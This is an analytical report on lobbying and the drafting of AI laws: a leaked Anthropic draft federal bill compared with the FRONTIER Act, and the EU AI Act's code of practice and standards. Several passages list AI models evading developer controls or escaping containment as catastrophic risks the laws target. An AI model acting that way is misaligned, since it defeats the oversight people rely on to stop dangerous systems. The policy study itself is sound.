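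The aides included senior lawyers on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican. The trip gave companies three days with people who would handle the bill, and consumer groups and unions could offer nothing similar at that price. But Shaw's dates don't show that the trip changed the draft. Obernolte had wanted preemption long before May, and he and Trahan had been negotiating for months. The legislative directors of Lieu and Foushee also went on the trip, yet Lieu rejected the draft as soon as it appeared. The draft also required audits, which ITI's members had reason to dislike because they had lobbied for voluntary safety standards.

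The aides came back on 31 May, and the published file dates from 2 June, so a late change was possible. A researcher would need a copy of the draft from before the trip to find one, and an email or a witness to connect any new wording to the companies in Austin.

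## Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic wrote a complete federal bill on the safety of frontier models and showed it confidentially to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained this early draft and published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would have let the government stop a dangerous model, but only through a process that safety advocates considered far too difficult. One of the angriest was Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

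### From policy paper to bill text

In June, Anthropic (2026) had set out what it wanted from governments in a policy paper called the Advanced AI Framework. Developers would test their most capable models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would review the results. The paper went further than California's law in one respect, because developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. It left policymakers to decide whether an agency could stop a dangerous model by itself or would have to go to court. Still, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which launched the framework, called for regulatory authority "with teeth".

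After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement that federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the company had therefore translated it into legislative language for offices already working on the subject. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement at length and replies point by point.

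The company's description of the draft changed over the next two months. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill represented the framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the preemption language too broad and said his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document, which he had not read.

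The chief executive probably told the truth when he said he hadn't read his company's bill, since he gains little by admitting it, although the admission also distances him from an unpopular text. He and Cimino both say that congressional offices asked for something in writing. That is plausible because few aides have technical training, but Cimino named no offices, so outsiders can't check what they asked for.

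The draft was also a loose translation of the framework, as this comparison shows.

| Subject | Framework, June | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Who can block it | An agency or a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The secretary of commerce |
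| Evaluators | Published standards, perhaps licences | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence |
| Power to set standards | Possible, with safeguards | None | Required within 180 days |
| State frontier laws | Overridden only by a rigorous federal law | Overridden | Overridden |

### What counts as dangerous enough

The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

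Cimino answered complaints about these figures by saying that they came directly from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define the disasters a company has to plan for. The draft would have protected developers by using them to limit when the government could step in. OpenAI's bill in Illinois had used New York's definition of critical harm in a similar way.

The FRONTIER Act is open to the same criticism, because its emergency orders depend on the same figures and also require the danger to be imminent. However, it covers more kinds of danger. If Alder had a model that could help someone make nerve gas, the secretary of commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act, because the act includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nerve gas was not on the draft's list, according to Reuters' summary. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

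### Evaluators who register themselves

The Commerce Department would have learned about most dangers from outside evaluators, who would periodically examine each developer and its models. The draft required them to register with the department, but Hashim (2026) found in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

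The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act have the same rule for their yearly audits. Payment is a smaller problem than the developer's ability to pick a lenient evaluator or decline to rehire a strict one.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this through licensing. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires officials to confirm that a verifier is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. They must revoke the licence if models it has checked turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. An easy-going verifier could therefore lose its business. (The Act is kind to verifiers in another way. After a disaster, victims could sue a licensed one only for wilful misconduct.)

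Anthropic's own framework warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The draft bill's self-certification would have helped developers looking for an easy review and put those that hired strict evaluators at a disadvantage.

### One dangerous model, two procedures

Suppose that Alder released a new model in February and hired an evaluator called Fern to review it. On 1 March, with six weeks of the review left, Fern concludes that the model gives amateurs workable help with a biological weapon and that the risk is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, events could go like this:

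1. Fern completes its assessment on 12 April. It must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of that date, so Commerce may not hear about the danger until 15 April. Fern could warn the department sooner, but the deadline wouldn't require it to.
2. Commerce can't order Alder to withdraw the model. It has to petition the federal district court in Washington and make a detailed case of its own, separate from Fern's findings.
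3. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or Fern, and has to consider the harm that an order would do to Alder, its users and the public.
4. Alder can keep selling access to the model until the judge rules against it. No other federal agency can suspend the model in the meantime.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when Fern reached its conclusion, so Commerce would learn of it by 4 March. This assumes that Fern has a licence and that Alder spends enough on AI to need a verifier. The secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order, which would take effect when officials delivered it to Alder. Alder could demand a hearing and later go to the same court in Washington, but its model would be offline in the meantime. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be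 a crime.

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected in particular to step 3, where the list of harms for the judge to consider includes the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The omission may matter less than he feared, because a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would be very unlikely to ignore the victims. But Alder's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed all the harms it wanted judges to weigh.

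The lack of deference could cause more trouble. A judge with no training in biology or machine learning would have to choose between the government's experts and Alder's, who know the model much better. Mowshowitz adds that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be the evaluator the developer chose.

### Protection from the government

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.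 Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company now focused on protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch".

The draft would have protected other developers and their customers from such orders too. If Alder earned all of its $20 billion a year from one model, a mistaken or vindictive 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act would cost it about $2.5 billion. The threat of an order alone could persuade Alder to give way on an unrelated matter.

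Mowshowitz takes the possibility of such threats seriously but would still have the model taken down first and the order quickly challenged in court afterwards, because Alder could recover from a wrongful order, while a catastrophe might be permanent. This argument is strong because the draft sets a high threshold. If the government can act only when more than 50 people are in imminent danger, it will seldom have an excuse to act, and when it does, people could die while it waits for a judge.

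Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Anthropic's framework had suggested another compromise, a provisional block that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would have limited abuse of the power to block models without leaving a dangerous model available during the lawsuit.

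It is also unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June order. It barred every department except Commerce from suspending a model, but the order came from Commerce, and Cimino said the draft did not replace the government's export controls. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit, since its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

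### Fixed federal rules and no state rules

The draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Developers would have known their obligations in advance without fearing that a hostile official would rewrite them, but a competent official who learned about a new danger couldn't have updated the rules either. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require officials to review their rules for safety plans every year. Hashim thought Anthropic's choice indefensible, given that its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said AI systems might become fully able to improve themselves the following year.

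Rigid federal rules matter more if states can't add their own. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These included the Illinois audit requirements that Anthropic had endorsed earlier in the year. The bill would have left in place state laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, as well as ordinary lawsuits under state common law.

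The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much the same, though the Act lets state attorneys general sue companies that break its rules. Anthropic's draft also tried to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model. The immediate effect might have been small, because New York had already given up its ban on unsafe releases, but no state could have passed such a ban later.

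Cimino argued in defence that some members of Congress are reluctant to vote for any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation. He said preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that the revised wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The framework had been stricter, allowing Congress to override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. The bill doesn't meet that condition, because it relies on self-certified evaluators and includes no power to set standards.

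Parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, otherwise one of the draft's harshest critics, praised its rules on companies' security and its provisions on automated AI research and models that escape containment. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credited the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that companies writing their own rules "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it". Anthropic's defenders could add that no other frontier developer is publicly known to have offered Congress a complete safety bill, though others may have offered bills that never leaked.

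### What the leak changed

In response to the leak, Anthropic promised to narrow the preemption clause and said it was open to changing the thresholds. Amodei also announced that he would join the company's lobbying in Washington and the states. Merchant (2026) argues in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that better wording would not solve the problem, because AI companies should not be writing these laws at all.

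There is much less evidence that the leak affected Congress. A month after the leak, Trahan stopped trying to preempt stronger state laws, but the election results and earlier pressure from safety groups could explain that on their own.

Without the leak, the public would have seen only the framework, and would reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was asking Congress for standards for evaluators and that it wanted preemption only in return for a strong federal law. Lobbying filings could have shown that the company was spending money on AI legislation, but probably not that it was circulating a draft weaker than the framework.

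If a member of Congress had introduced the draft, it would have appeared under that member's name. A researcher checking for text reuse would have found that its damage thresholds also appear in SB 53, and might have concluded that an aide had copied them from the California law. The offices that received the draft can still borrow from it without having to tell anyone.

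## The EU AI Act: a law first drafted by civil servants

Anthropic could send its draft to any congressional office, and any member could have introduced it, but in the European Union only the European Commission may propose a law on AI. Its officials wrote the first text of the AI Act, which the Commission published on 21 April 2021. That text had no rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones that later powered ChatGPT. Companies, governments and campaigners spent two years trying to influence the wording, and the law that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 had a separate set of rules for these models.

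### The drafters and their advisers

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting. He had worked for technology start-ups in the United States and returned to Europe in 2017, according to IESE Insight. A European Angel Summit conference biography, *Gabriele Mazzini*, says he co-wrote the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. "Co-drafted" is probably accurate, since he worked in a team at DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy.

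The Commission had also appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group in 2018. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that nearly half of the members represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor in the group, complained that it had deleted "red lines", or non-negotiable principles, and called this "ethics-washing". Google's representative reportedly suggested copying a phrase from the company's own ethics guidelines.

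The group's 2019 guidelines listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. These four reappeared in the proposal as legal duties for high-risk systems, so a group in which companies held many seats supplied some of the Act's vocabulary. But companies had promoted such principles as self-regulation, and the officials turned them into law. The officials also proposed to ban a few uses, such as scoring people's trustworthiness from their behaviour, which partly restored Metzinger's red lines.

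The white paper led to a public consultation and then an impact assessment, which compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. The officials chose binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for most of the rest. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that receives money from the largest technology companies, led the supporting study. One of its researchers, Andrea Renda, sat on the expert group while holding a Google-sponsored chair at the College of Europe. He said he saw no conflict of interest. Schyns shows that the companies were close to the Commission's advisers but doesn't trace any clause of the proposal to the companies.

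### A law modelled on product safety

The officials took the Act's basic design from EU law on products such as toys and lifts. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the proposal as a mixture of prohibitions and a conformity assessment system adapted from product-safety law. In such a system, the maker has to show that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. Suppose a company wanted to sell the software that scored Asha's job application. Under the 2021 proposal, it would have gone through these steps:

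1. The company states what the software is for. Ranking job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the strict rules apply.
2. It sets up risk management, checks its training data, writes technical documentation and makes sure that people can oversee the software.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment itself. The proposal reserved outside checks mainly for products that already needed them, such as many medical devices, and for systems that identify people at a distance.
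4. It adds a CE mark and can sell the software anywhere in the EU.

A chatbot would usually have fallen into a lower-risk class, where the maker only had to tell people they were talking to a machine. Makers of spam filters and video games had no new duties.

The requirements in step 2 are broad, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards, and the authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. Schyns cites researchers who called these bodies "arguably the most important actor" in the regulation. The civil servants who wrote the duties therefore left much of their practical meaning to bodies that company representatives dominate.

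This design protects Asha better than Workday's model bill did, because the EU proposal covered the software based on its purpose, regardless of how much it influenced the decision. But the purpose test doesn't work for a model that can rank applicants, translate novels and write code. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". The officials could have known about such models, since OpenAI had begun offering its language model GPT-3 to customers in 2020, but the template they chose had no obvious place for them.

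### General-purpose models enter the text

In the Council, the government that holds the presidency drafts the compromises, and the presidency changes every six months. Slovenia wrote the first compromise in November 2021, drawing on written comments from 18 member states, according to a Council progress report. Its new Article 52a left general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reasoning, which follows from the product template: a system that can answer questions or translate has no "intended purpose", so selling it should not trigger any duties.

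Some people who worry about AI's long-term dangers welcomed even this. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that regulation of general AI was being considered for the first time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, lobbied for the Act to cover these systems. The released lobbying papers come mostly from companies, so it is harder to tell whether the institute influenced any particular clause.

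France took over the presidency in 2022 and deleted Slovenia's exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that three new articles, 4a to 4c, would have covered systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". Companies making these systems would have had some of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even before anyone chose a use for them.

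Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose systems. In a paper of 11 July 2022, it argued that some requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which held the next presidency, that the Act needed no section on these systems. In September, the US government sent the Czechs an informal paper calling the duties "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". The similar wording may mean that the US paper drew on Google's, but such words are common in complaints about regulation.

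In its common position of 6 December 2022, the Council left the Commission to decide later, in secondary rules, which duties should apply to general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory places this decision just after the launch of ChatGPT, but Open Future notes that the wording had not changed since a Czech draft of late September, two months before the launch. Schyns concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. It may have helped, but some governments had already said in May, before Google's paper arrived, that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI.

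### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. One source at the Commission later complained that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper setting out its views on what good regulation should look like. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for the paper.

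OpenAI proposed exact wording for several clauses, including an exemption in the French text for companies that banned all high-risk uses in their instructions. A company would lose this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. If a company forbade recruiters to rank applicants with its model, then studied how customers used the model and found recruiters doing so anyway, it would lose the exemption, while a competitor that never checked would keep it. OpenAI suggested exempting companies that banned high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The argument for this change is good, though the change would also have suited OpenAI, which said it already took such measures.

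OpenAI also asked for the removal of a Parliament amendment that treated a system as high-risk if its text could pass as a person's. It thought labels on AI-generated content would be enough. The version that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, told Perrigo.

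OpenAI also wanted to keep low-risk tools, such as software that drafts job advertisements or exam questions for people to edit, out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, said an exemption added later "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But other companies had asked for something similar, so the exemption can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. Like Workday's "controlling factor" clause, it raises the question of how much a tool has to influence a decision before the law covers it. The adopted Act partly answers this by treating any listed tool that profiles people as high-risk, which would include the software that scored Asha.

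### The Parliament's foundation models

As lead members, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, drafted the Parliament's position together. Tudorache explained in CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that he had prepared by chairing a special committee on AI. In March 2023, the two members proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if the systems produced complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that weren't risky at all.

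Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 meetings between members and lobbyists about AI that month, more than in any other month it examined. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported four each. The Parliament then dropped the high-risk label and wrote a separate Article 28b for "foundation models". It took the term from a Stanford University paper and largely copied the paper's definition. Developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

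OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported the new category. Chander thought the rules were much narrower than the Parliament's earlier ideas. Both reactions suggest the change favoured the companies, though the Parliament still went much further than the Council.

### Companies edit the drafts

The Commission, Parliament and Council began negotiating on 14 June 2023, the same day the Parliament voted. Documents released by the Swedish government show how closely companies followed the talks. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' own format, with the three institutions' positions side by side. The fourth column, where the agreed text would have gone, was headed "Meta's suggestion".

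Microsoft appears to have known about one important change before the public did. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a 17 October note to national ambassadors, outlined stricter rules for "very capable foundation models". Nobody could yet measure such capabilities reliably, so the note suggested using the amount of computing in training instead. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft had already asked negotiators to concentrate on the most capable models. The company could have found out through the national delegations, all of which the presidency had consulted between 4 and 12 October, according to the note. Google, by contrast, wanted negotiators to reject the new tier.

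### France, Germany and Italy object

In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), which blamed pressure from two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and the Act seemed at risk.

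Both companies had exceptional access. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government adopted this argument. Mistral had about 20 employees, but one of its advisers was Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. As a minister in 2022, O said, "we need more regulation." A year later he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies against the Parliament's text.

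France's position had changed too. Its presidency had added general-purpose systems to the Council's draft in May 2022, almost a year before Mistral was founded. A presidency is supposed to act for all the member states, so that draft may not have reflected France's view. Still, the most obvious reason for the change is that France now had Mistral to protect.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some people involved in the negotiations had noticed that large American companies lobbied less towards the end, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The deal shows that the two companies had interests in common, but Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

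### Two drafts in eight days

The final rules took shape in two drafts written shortly before the last negotiating session. The Council of the European Union circulated the first to the ambassadors on 28 November. The second, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December, when the session began.

| Subject | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
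| Computing that brings extra duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Number of users that brings extra duties | 10,000 business users | No such test |
| Evaluating the model | All developers | Only developers with extra duties |
| Testing the model by attacking it | No rule | Only developers with extra duties |
| Summary of training content | Published by all | Published by all |
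| Open models | No exemption yet | Exempt from most duties, unless the extra ones apply |

The December draft extended the upper tier to more models and reduced the duties in the lower one. Cedar's model, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, would have fallen below the November draft's computing threshold, but under the December draft Cedar would have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A smaller developer would no longer have had to evaluate its model. The exemption for open models helped Mistral, which published some of its models openly.

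Neither draft gives a reason for cutting the computing threshold to a tenth of its earlier level. The December draft marks changes from a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission's officials, who had left these models out in 2021, were evidently drafting the compromise on them. The institutions reached a deal after 36 hours of talks. The adopted Act kept the threshold of 10^25, and California later chose one ten times as high.

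### Requests and results

| Who asked | Request | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Refused |
| Microsoft | No references to independent experts | Granted: developers may evaluate their own models |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta | No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Refused: developers publish a summary of training content |
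| Microsoft | Focus on energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Mostly granted: developers document only energy use |
| Aleph Alpha | Regulate uses, not models | Refused |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct instead of binding rules | Partly granted: the duties are binding, but following a code of practice can show compliance |
| Over 100 civil society groups | Don't let companies decide that a listed use isn't high-risk | Refused, though the Parliament's own lawyers had criticised the rule |

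Corporate Europe Observatory says that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies "captured" the process. It cites Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who called the final law "perfectly manageable for us". Companies did get rid of most outside checks, and 84 of the 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. But the companies lost on the main question of whether the law should regulate models at all. Mensch's remark is also ambiguous, because a well-designed law would be manageable for a small company too.

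### The effects of official authorship

Because civil servants wrote the first draft, much more of this history is on record than for SB 53. The Commission had to release OpenAI's paper on request, while California's legislature could withhold the emails of the senator who wrote the bill. But outsiders can't use information requests to find out what lobbyists told individual members of the Parliament. Most members did not have to report their meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. Records can also come out too late to inform a vote, as when Perrigo published OpenAI's paper six days after the Parliament had voted on its position.

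The officials' proposal consistently set stricter duties for riskier uses, but they could not stop legislators from changing it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that the Parliament blended a fundamental-rights agenda into the product-safety framework, against pressure from the Commission. Its additions included a ban on systems that read people's emotions in schools and workplaces. In Brighteye's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead drafter and now one of its critics, calls this ban problematic because it is so rigid, and says that separate rules for each sector could have been easier on small companies. A European Parliament question, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes him as saying that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high".

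His team's product template survived the arrival of large language models only because negotiators added a second system beside it. The Act now regulates products by their purpose and the most powerful models by the computing used to train them. If Dogwood builds a hiring tool on Alder's model, Dogwood has to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, although it didn't train the model and can't inspect the training data. It depends on documentation that Alder must supply, and Alder may withhold trade secrets. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, supervises Alder's model, while national authorities generally supervise Dogwood's tool. If the tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the regulators may first have to work out which company caused the problem.

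## After the EU AI Act: the code of practice, technical standards and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its text did not tell companies exactly how to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must reduce "systemic" risks, and makers of high-risk systems must bring the remaining risks down to an "acceptable" level. Other people have to work out what these words require. Thirteen experts wrote a code of practice for the models, and a private committee is writing technical standards for high-risk systems. In November 2025, before the high-risk rules had begun to apply, the Commission proposed changing the Act itself through a package called the Digital Omnibus.

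### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the 13 experts in September 2024. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops.

The experts who chaired the working groups also held separate workshops for the companies whose models the code would cover. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an app and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could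 not unmute themselves and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

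A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants could not attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, saying the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society at all. The experts also had good reason to ask developers which tests were feasible. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but most of them were muted.

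The campaigners also objected to the three firms the Commission had hired to help run the process. One, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and another was CEPS, the think tank partly funded by large technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaigners were taking a conflict-of-interest complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders said the firms organised meetings and summarised written comments. A biased summary could have misled the experts, but the campaigners did not identify one.

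### One risk through successive drafts

The second draft, under discussion in early 2025, divided risks into two groups. Companies had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but could merely consider those on a second list. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft used identical words in their lobbying papers to ask for it to become optional.

In the third draft, the experts moved it to the optional list. Companies now had to examine the risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of their model. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with a model in the Act's upper tier must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It largely leaves companies to decide whether a threat to fundamental rights is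 serious enough to add.

The matching papers show that the two companies worked from a common text, perhaps one from a trade association, but not why the experts agreed. The companies had a reasonable legal argument, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the experts could have kept discrimination on the list.

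They also had to write something that companies would sign. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had expressed doubts. One civil society participant thought the organisers wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Google signed the final code, but Meta refused.

The wording on copyright also softened. Suppose Alder buys a large collection of digital books from a data broker. The second draft would have required "copyright due diligence", which presumably meant checking whether the broker had the right to sell them. The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", which Alder could perhaps have met by emailing the broker a question. Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. Pfister Fetz replied that the companies had never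 asked authors for permission, and that authors now had to prove someone had used their work.

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on copyright and fundamental rights. His admission about the concessions is more credible than his claim of success, since he had wanted a strong code.

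The code may also have narrowed the Act in at least one place. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code lets companies leave out some information on energy use that the Act requires. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the start of the Ombudsman's inquiry to 19 February 2026.

### How a standard gains legal force

Technical standards have a stronger legal effect than the code. Consider the maker of the hiring software that scored Asha. The Act tells the company to check its training data for bias but does not say which test to use or how much bias is too much. A standard can supply the answer through this process:

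1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised it in 2025.
2. Experts on the bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, write the text. They join through national standards organisations. The public can comment on a draft before the committee finishes it.
3. Commission officials check the result against the Act. If they approve it, they publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
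4. Only then does following the standard bring a presumption of compliance, limited to the duties it covers.

The company can choose another method, but it would then have to show that its method is good enough. Most companies will probably follow the standard.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that this could protect a company without protecting the people its software affects. If a standard lists steps for finding and correcting bias, a company could complete them all and "the harm may still be there". Asha could then lose the job because of biased software that carries a valid CE mark. The EU had previously used such standards mainly for health and safety, where it is easier to agree on a test. An engineer can measure whether a toy catches fire, but deciding how to rank job applicants fairly is partly a political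 question.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts members from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other websites to identify 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

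The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said the committee had more than 200 members and acknowledged that industry had a majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the members. It based this on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

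The membership may have changed, but the difference could also come from the categories. A consultant counts as commercial in the campaigners' figures but might count as independent in the questionnaire. Removing all 24 consultants from the business total lowers the business share from 55% to 38%. Both counts also have limitations. The campaigners could find only people who advertise their work online, and the Commission cannot check the questionnaire against the membership list, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert.

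A headcount can also miss how a large company gains influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Shrishak added that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies with an internal policy can offer it as a starting point.

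Other groups have some influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

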